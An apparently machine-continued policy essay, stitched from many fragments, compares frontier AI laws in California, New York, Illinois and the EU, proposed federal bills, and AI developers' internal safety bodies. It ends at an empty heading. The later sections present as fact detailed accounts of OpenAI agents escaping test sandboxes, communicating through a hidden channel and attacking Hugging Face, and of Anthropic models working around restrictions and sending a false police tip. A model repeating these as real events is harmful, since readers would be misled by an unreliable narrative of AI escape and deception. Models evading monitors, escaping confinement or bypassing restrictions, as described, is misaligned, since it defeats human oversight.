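A direct way for employees to report to the state would have helped in several of the cases. Thakur's letter started the Ranbaxy investigation, while the people who knew about Boeing's simulator result or TD's unmonitored transfers raised concerns internally or not at all. But a tip only helps if the regulator acts on it, and the FDA was slow even with Thakur's help.

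### Hindsight and missing successes

Governments investigate disasters much more thoroughly than uneventful years. Suppose 100 of 1,000 banks have a long list of open findings, and two of those 100 fail while the other 998 banks survive. Investigators will see that both failed banks had plenty of warnings, which makes the supervisors look negligent. But 98 of the 100 banks with the same warnings survived, perhaps because they fixed their problems or the problems were less serious. The warnings would still be useful, but they wouldn't justify closing every bank that had them.

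The same bias affects judgements about internal safety bodies. If an ethics board rejects a lethal study or a quality unit destroys a bad batch, there is usually no death to investigate. These cases show how internal enforcement can fail, but not how often it does. They also provide no basis for comparing self-governance with direct inspection, because every organisation had both.

Hindsight also makes the important warnings easier to find. Investigators who search years of messages at a large bank will probably find an employee joking about its controls, whether or not the controls are bad. The joke at TD is persuasive mainly because the figures on unmonitored transactions support it. The 2012 simulator result stands out now, but Boeing's engineers were dealing with thousands of test results.

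The investigators also have their own interests. TD negotiated its statement of facts and promised not to contradict it in public. In its 2023 review, the Fed was describing its own mistakes. *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) reports one critic's complaint that the review omitted the Silicon Valley Bank chief executive's seat on the San Francisco Fed's board. Admissions against interest, such as Hopkins's concession about its consent form, are more credible.

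A government could reduce the selection problem by choosing a few organisations at random each year and investigating them as thoroughly as if they had failed. It would then learn how many healthy banks have 31 open findings, and how often an internal officer's warning leads to a repair that nobody outside the organisation hears about.

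## What frontier AI laws delegate and what they let the state inspect

TD Bank's examiners relied on what managers told them, and the employees who knew about the simulator result worked for Boeing. The first American laws on frontier AI also depend heavily on what companies choose to write down. They require developers to publish and report more, but give the state few ways to check what they say.

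California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first of three state laws. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual outside audits from 2028. In Europe, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Two American bills would give government more control. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it before House committees. A California legislator introduced the ASSURE Act on December 7.

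The American laws and bills mostly define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵. California and New York impose their main duties only on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Writing the framework

California's SB 53, reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and internal governance. The law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards.

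*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does almost nothing about these risks, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The second objection is slightly overstated, because the company must publish a material change within 30 days and justify it. Outsiders can therefore see the change, but no official can refuse it, whereas under Braithwaite's proposal a state agency could have sent it back.

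ARI thought New York's original bill was stronger because it required reasonable safety protocols. But Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the section on frameworks now uses the same language as California's.

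A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, will be able to write rules to implement the state's act. According to the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), these could include new reporting duties, such as sending frameworks to the office or providing more information after an incident. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that California gave its agency no comparably broad power. New York's office could therefore require much more reporting without a new statute, but its power to require reports does not allow it to enter a laboratory.

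The EU sets firmer duties. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. A signatory writes its own framework, including its own criteria for acceptable risk, and sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

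The Code is also the most specific about internal safety bodies. It assigns oversight of systemic risk to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body, and responsibility for managing the risk to senior executives. An executive such as a chief risk officer monitors how the risk is managed and cannot also run research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance that the risk management works. The arrangement is much like that at large banks and has the same main weakness, which is that the risk officer has no formal veto over a release.

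The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would still have each company write its own framework, but the framework would have to meet minimum requirements. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue these requirements and would review them every year. If the requirements were demanding, a company could no longer satisfy the law with an empty framework.

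### Choosing and paying the checker

California's SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to hire any. New York's bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In both states, the company's own staff therefore do the routine checking.

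Illinois kept the audit requirement, and its law makes major developers undergo an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The developer hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Otherwise the law broadly follows California's model, in which the company writes the framework and makes the release decisions.

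California signed two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to be audited. The first, SB 813, has changed so much that many descriptions of it are out of date. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave companies civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. By June 2026, according to an analysis from the California Assembly, the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards. The signed law includes neither the immunity nor the commission.

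The signed law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The company under assessment may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report annually on its methods and funding, but the law doesn't require it to give the state its findings about particular companies. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry has a say in the standards as well as in who assesses it.

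No company has to hire one of these organisations, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company might still want an assessment because an audit under these standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This provision gives companies a modest incentive to buy the cosmetic compliance that Krawiec described.

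The second law, AB 1405, will require people who audit AI systems for compliance with California law to join a public registry from January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit or conduct an audit if they have a conflicting financial interest. The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the Attorney General. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the signed version dropped that rule, so an auditor can write a lenient report and then apply for a job there. The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't provide for routine back-checks of the auditor's work.

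In the EU, signatories to the Code must have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company chooses and pays these evaluators too, but the AI Office can appoint its own experts when it investigates a model.

#### Two auditors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of hired auditor. A large developer would hire one kind every year to check whether it follows its own framework. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor could have no financial interest in the company, and payment could not depend on the result. The company could require the auditor to work on company premises and could restrict note-taking and copying.

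A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Licensing gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair. But verifiers would be largely immune from lawsuits and have few possible clients. If six companies qualified and three verifiers shared them equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its business. The bill partly acknowledges this problem by requiring GAO to report every year on whether verifiers are independent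 of the industry.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. This would be a kind of back-check, but the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do it. Unlike the Gujarat reform, the bill also doesn't set a minimum number of back-checks.

The ASSURE Act is the only one of these measures that routinely requires assigned evaluators. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, describes state-assigned evaluators embedded in companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Their independence would also depend on who pays them and how long they stay. An evaluator who works in one laboratory for years could become as familiar with its managers as an FDA investigator is on a third visit.

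### Information that reaches the state

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers submit both the incident reports and the summaries through the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

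*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence while the risks are uncertain. Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies verify what they say. This division of labour is reasonable, but SB 53 gives the government few means of verification. The law doesn't let the office demand a company's test results, question its staff or run its own tests. Unless an employee tells them more, officials can only compare one company document with another.

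SB 53 also lets a company redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents. The company must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but the law doesn't require it to give the state a copy. In Europe, the AI Office receives the unredacted framework, and under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive the full text of any redacted publication.

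Whistleblowers may therefore be SB 53's best source of independent information. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Each large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell its directors about the reports every quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive it. These rules make it harder for a company to ignore reports the way ADT ignored its hotline calls.

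New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and funds its office with fees from large developers. The office therefore doesn't have to negotiate for money in the state budget each year, but the fees don't give it access to unpublished test results.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Neither article mentions visiting a company's offices or interviewing its staff, so they don't give the Commission the freedom of a bank supervisor who sits in on meetings.

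Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary and the company would receive the verifier's report at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain to the verifier what it was doing about each recommendation, and 30 days to report to the government. The government could read the full report and its supporting evidence. Simultaneous delivery would remove one opportunity to hide a finding, because management wouldn't see the final report before the government did. Management could still influence the verifier before the report was final.

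### Powers to stop a model

Under SB 53, the company alone decides whether to release a model. The Attorney General can sue for a fine, but the law contains no procedure for suspending a model.

New York's law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays the fee, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement mainly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company can meet this registration requirement however dangerous its model is.

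In the EU, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a model's risk, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. Ignoring such a request can lead to a fine.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the clearest power to stop work. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A verifier who found an imminent risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours.

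These limits protect companies from an arbitrary shutdown but leave a gap for serious dangers that aren't yet imminent. The bill punishes a very large developer for failing to explain its response to a verifier's recommendations, but not directly for failing to carry them out. The Under Secretary could write rules about when correction is mandatory. Without such rules, a company could accumulate unresolved findings, much as Silicon Valley Bank did.

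The ASSURE Act would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one.

| Law or bill | Who writes the framework | Who chooses and pays the main checker | What the state can see | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Company | Company uses its own staff and can hire outsiders | Published documents, incident reports, internal-use summaries and staff tips | Company |
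| RAISE Act (New York) | Company, subject to any state rules | Company uses its own staff and can hire outsiders | Much the same as California, plus anything new rules require | Company, once it has registered |
| EU AI Act and Code | Company, within legal duties | Company, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | Documents on demand, and the model itself | Company or Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Company, above a federal minimum | Company, from licensed verifiers if it is very large | Verifiers' full reports and evidence | Company or Secretary of Commerce |
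| ASSURE Act (bill) | Company, subject to state safety requirements | State assigns the evaluators | Faster incident reports, and information disclosed under emergency orders | Company or Office of Emergency Services |

The American state laws may not survive in their current form. A federal executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT names New York's and California's as prime targets. The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, and Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. The bill could replace three weak state regimes with a stronger federal one, but it could also end them before anyone learns which works best.

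### The price of a violation

Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion saves $100 million by skipping a safeguard that its framework promises, perhaps because it can release a model a few weeks sooner. The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed $100 million to deter the company.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a company that gained $100 million from a violation would keep $99 million even if the state were certain to detect it. The Attorney General might divide the conduct into several violations, but would have to prove more than 100 of them, each with the maximum fine, for the penalties to exceed the gain. New York's caps are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so it would take 35 violations with maximum fines to exceed the same gain.

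The FRONTIER Act has the same $1 million figure but counts each day as a separate violation. EU fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, so the chance of detection has to exceed 100 / 1,500, or about 7 percent.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty in the example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
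| SB 53 | $1 million | Even certain detection fails |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | Even certain detection fails |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 200 days | $200 million | More than 50 percent |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting a year | $365 million | More than 27 percent |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | More than about 7 percent |

These are maximum penalties, and actual fines may be much lower. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the fine would be $150 million, and the Commission would have to detect two thirds of violations to deter them. A fine based on turnover is also a weaker deterrent for a company with small sales and rich investors. At a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum fine is $60 million, which is less than the gain from a violation.

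A company that violates SB 53 may lose more than the fine. Customers may leave, investors may object, and people harmed by a model may sue under other laws. For a large developer, these losses could easily exceed $1 million, so the law's publication rules may deter more than its penalties do. But the rules only help if someone discovers the violation, and the law gives the state few means of doing so.

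A very large fine also gives a company more reason to buy a checker's silence. In Tirole's model, if a company facing a $1.5 billion penalty can pass 20 percent of that amount to a checker as a bribe, the checker will report honestly only if they would lose more than $300 million by hiding a violation. No employee has that much to lose. The example is extreme, since few companies would risk such a large bribe, but promotions and bonuses could buy silence for much less. Europe's higher fines therefore make it more important for the Commission to use its own access and not rely on the company's risk officer.

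Another gap in SB 53 is that its penalties section covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

### Models used only inside companies

A developer can use a new model for months before selling access to it, for example to write code or do AI research. A law that applies only at release would miss much of this period. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers list the possibility of AI fully automating its own development among the challenges that California still has to address.

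SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But the company doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to others, so the public might not learn that an internal model exists. The company must send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the state's office must agree to a different schedule, and under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to agree.

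SB 53's definition of an incident leaves another gap. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is a separate category, but it counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An internal model could therefore escape its controls without triggering the reporting duty, as long as it did no physical harm. Whether any real incidents have fallen outside the duty this way is disputed. New York uses nearly the same definition.

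The FRONTIER Act would remove the requirement that theft or loss of control cause death or injury before it must be reported. The ASSURE Act would also cover more loss-of-control incidents and require reports within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The EU's Code already requires reports of the theft of a model's weights, including theft by the model itself, even if nobody is hurt.

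Europe has a different problem, because the AI Act generally applies to models that a company places on the EU market. A recital excludes some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals explain the law but don't create duties, so the Act's reach over internal models is open to argument. A model that a company trains and uses only in the United States, and never offers in Europe, appears to be outside the Commission's reach. Once the company sells the model in Europe, it should, under the Code, also have assessed the risks during development.

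Revenue thresholds can also exclude the companies for which internal use matters most. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion, trains a frontier model and uses it only for its own research. It has no revenue, so it isn't a large developer under SB 53 and needs neither a framework nor internal-use summaries. It would also be exempt from these duties under the FRONTIER Act, which imposes them only on developers with both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue, although the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. The ASSURE Act would cover the laboratory because its threshold depends only on spending.

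The ASSURE Act would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before they use it internally. Such a rule needs to define when internal use begins, because engineers test partly trained models throughout development, and some tests that reveal dangerous abilities involve giving the model real work.

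## The record of AI developers' internal safety bodies

California's SB 53 leaves each company to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or use internally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published documents describing who makes that decision. Several incidents in 2026 showed how some of these arrangements work under pressure.

### Who decides on safety

Anthropic's main internal safety body is one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. A 2025 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits it to having this officer, who decides with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

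Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became the company's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. He has plenty of authority but little independence from the research. The EU's Code of Practice rules out combining the two roles, so Anthropic would need someone else to monitor risk in Europe.

OpenAI divides safety oversight between staff and directors. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, whose latest version as of September 2026 dates from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release it. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The directors' Safety and Security Committee can demand reports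 and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 names several councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that may review and approve the company's plan when a model nears a dangerous capability. It gives much less detail than OpenAI's framework about who sits on these bodies and whether the chief executive can overrule them.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Power over a release |
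|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Test results, safeguard assessments and staff reports of breaches | Decides with the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Recommends |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | Reports it asks for, and its chair can attend company board meetings | Can halt it |
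| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | Plans for handling dangerous capabilities | Review and approve the plans |

Of the developers' internal safety bodies, only OpenAI's board committee resembles an ethics committee that can refuse a study against management's wishes. Two state governments have helped to protect that power.

### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charitable assets, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

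The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit and gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but may attend all of the company's board meetings. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

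Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists matching conditions, including that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. But they made that authority harder to remove. If OpenAI abolished the committee's power to halt releases, it would break the memorandum, and California could go to court. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making other material changes to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission.

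The state gained very little power to inspect. Senior company staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter and provide timely information. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control. The memorandum protects the internal safety committee but doesn't give the state access to models, test results or the committee's minutes, so the state has no way to check the committee's work.

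The committee also has little independence. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, objected that the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors means little when the two boards are nearly identical. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring, reports that in September 2026 nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and that OpenAI had not yet named the second separate director due by late October. The coalition found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any dedicated staff. Without staff, the committee would depend on the company to tell it what to examine, as the Johns Hopkins ethics board depended on its researchers.

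When the restructuring went through, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But in May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested the delay of a model twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. This testimony is good evidence that the veto works at least sometimes, though the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed how many models the committee had reviewed, what worried it, and what the company changed during the delays.

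### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy became more flexible over time, and the 2025 version allowed temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level if the required safeguards weren't ready. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied the standard to a new model.

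Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Kaplan told Time that making such commitments alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports in place of the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that these reports assess the total risk, the risk that Anthropic itself adds (the marginal risk) and the company's reasons for continuing. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Anthropic could therefore report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptable and still train the next model.

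Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in the same Time article that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever triggering an alarm. In November 2026 the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the abandoned pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic made this change openly and gave reasons, so it isn't drift in the strict sense. Its argument about competitors may be correct. But the promise to stop was most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed it as that situation was getting closer. A Responsible Scaling Officer who wants to halt training can no longer rely on a rule and now has to win an argument about marginal risk.

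### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 barred the release of any model with more than "medium" risk. After the April 2025 revision, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

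The new version is looser in only some respects. The old rating measured the risk left after safeguards. The new one measures the model's ability, and whether the safeguards are sufficient is judged afterwards, so "Medium" in one version and "High" in the other don't measure the same thing. But the revision did remove persuasion from the risks tracked under the framework and gave less priority to safety drills.

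In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of SB 53 and the EU's Code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first. The older framework assigns the Safety Advisory Group specific decisions and requires safeguards during the development of the most dangerous models. The new one mainly covers models released to outsiders, and under it OpenAI "may" consult external experts. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the new framework, and the Safety and Security Committee receives material updates "for oversight".

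OpenAI says that the two documents serve different purposes, and that the older one describes where its practice goes beyond the law. This is a reasonable but cautious way to organise compliance. A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer of them in the enforceable document. SB 53 may therefore have strengthened enforcement of OpenAI's commitments but reduced the number it covers.

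Meanwhile, the older framework was becoming outdated. OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached the "Critical" level, for which it had not yet specified safeguards. In September 2026, when the framework was 17 months old, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

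In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company presented the rewrite as part of a broader tightening and not just a reaction to the summer's security breach. The new rules came out in pieces. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to document the safety of any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, but OpenAI described this as an aspiration. In October, OpenAI ended live internet access during frontier training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

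These rules are stricter, so a company can also revise its framework towards greater safety. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for writing the safeguards for Critical models after it already had such a model, although the framework was meant to settle them beforehand, when commercial pressure was lower.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which did much of this work, at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each type of risk all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks. Whether a recognisable team remains matters less than whether someone below the head of safety still sees all the evidence about a model.

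### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

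Not For Private Gain assembled the following chronology from OpenAI's reports, the press and a conference talk by OpenAI researchers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents used an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed such messages in May but didn't grasp what they meant |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" |
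| July 4 | The agents' activity crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly disclosed that it had been attacked |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's staff had the first clue in May, at least seven weeks before the public learned that the models involved were OpenAI's. Twenty-four days before the public learned this, staff decided not to stop the tests. Reuters reported that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had carried out the attack. The automated monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous.

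The internal checkers detected something but underestimated it. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which sounds like the engineers in Vaughan's study of Challenger, who judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted. No public evidence shows whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee before July. If nobody did, the committee could not have used its power to halt releases, and that power might not have helped anyway, because the attack came from a test, not a release. A year earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had warned that companies had no visible governance for models used only internally, and had proposed a dedicated board to oversee such use.

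OpenAI disclosed a great deal afterwards, and much of the criticism relies on details it released. The company published a technical report in August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

### Unintended actions by Anthropic's models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar events and found that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Not For Private Gain notes that those tests had been set up wrongly, whereas OpenAI's models had defeated working barriers. On October 9, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

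Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic found these events by searching its own records, and it published embarrassing cases that outsiders might never have traced to it. That counts in favour of self-governance. But its routine monitoring had missed the events at the time. A false tip does little harm if someone marks it as spam, but a two-month delay would be serious if a model were attacking a hospital's network.

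### Did SB 53 require a report?

The false police tip almost certainly fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, since it injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. It is less clear whether the duty covered the attack on Hugging Face. No one is known to have been hurt, which rules out the category for loss of control, but the attack might qualify as a model deceiving its developer, because the agents used a hidden channel and escaped their confinement. OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception, or that the attack didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

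The deadline would be just as open to argument, because a developer has 15 days from when it discovers an incident. If OpenAI discovered the incident when it learned in July that the models had attacked Hugging Face, its public disclosure on July 21 came well within that time. If it discovered the incident on June 27, when its responders linked the suspicious activity to the tests, the deadline was July 12. A company that is slow to understand its own evidence therefore gets more time to report the incident. Reports under the law aren't public, so outsiders can't tell from the disclosures alone whether OpenAI filed one.

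### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent claim that a developer had broken SB 53. It accused OpenAI of violating its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. According to a Fortune report that month, the group argued that the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but was confident that it had complied.

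The Preparedness Framework gives each side some support. It requires a model rated High to have adequate safeguards before release, and it treats misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model as separate dangers, as the Midas Project's argument requires. But it also lists inability to act autonomously as one possible ground for considering a model safe from misbehaviour. The case would then depend on how well OpenAI had tested for that inability and whether the Safety Advisory Group had accepted the evidence.

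Based on the published text, the allegation is plausible but unproven, and SB 53 doesn't let the Attorney General demand the internal reports that would help settle it. The same complaint would be harder to make about a model released after May 2026, because OpenAI now designates its shorter framework, in which it mostly promises "appropriate" measures, as the one that SB 53 covers.

### The pauses

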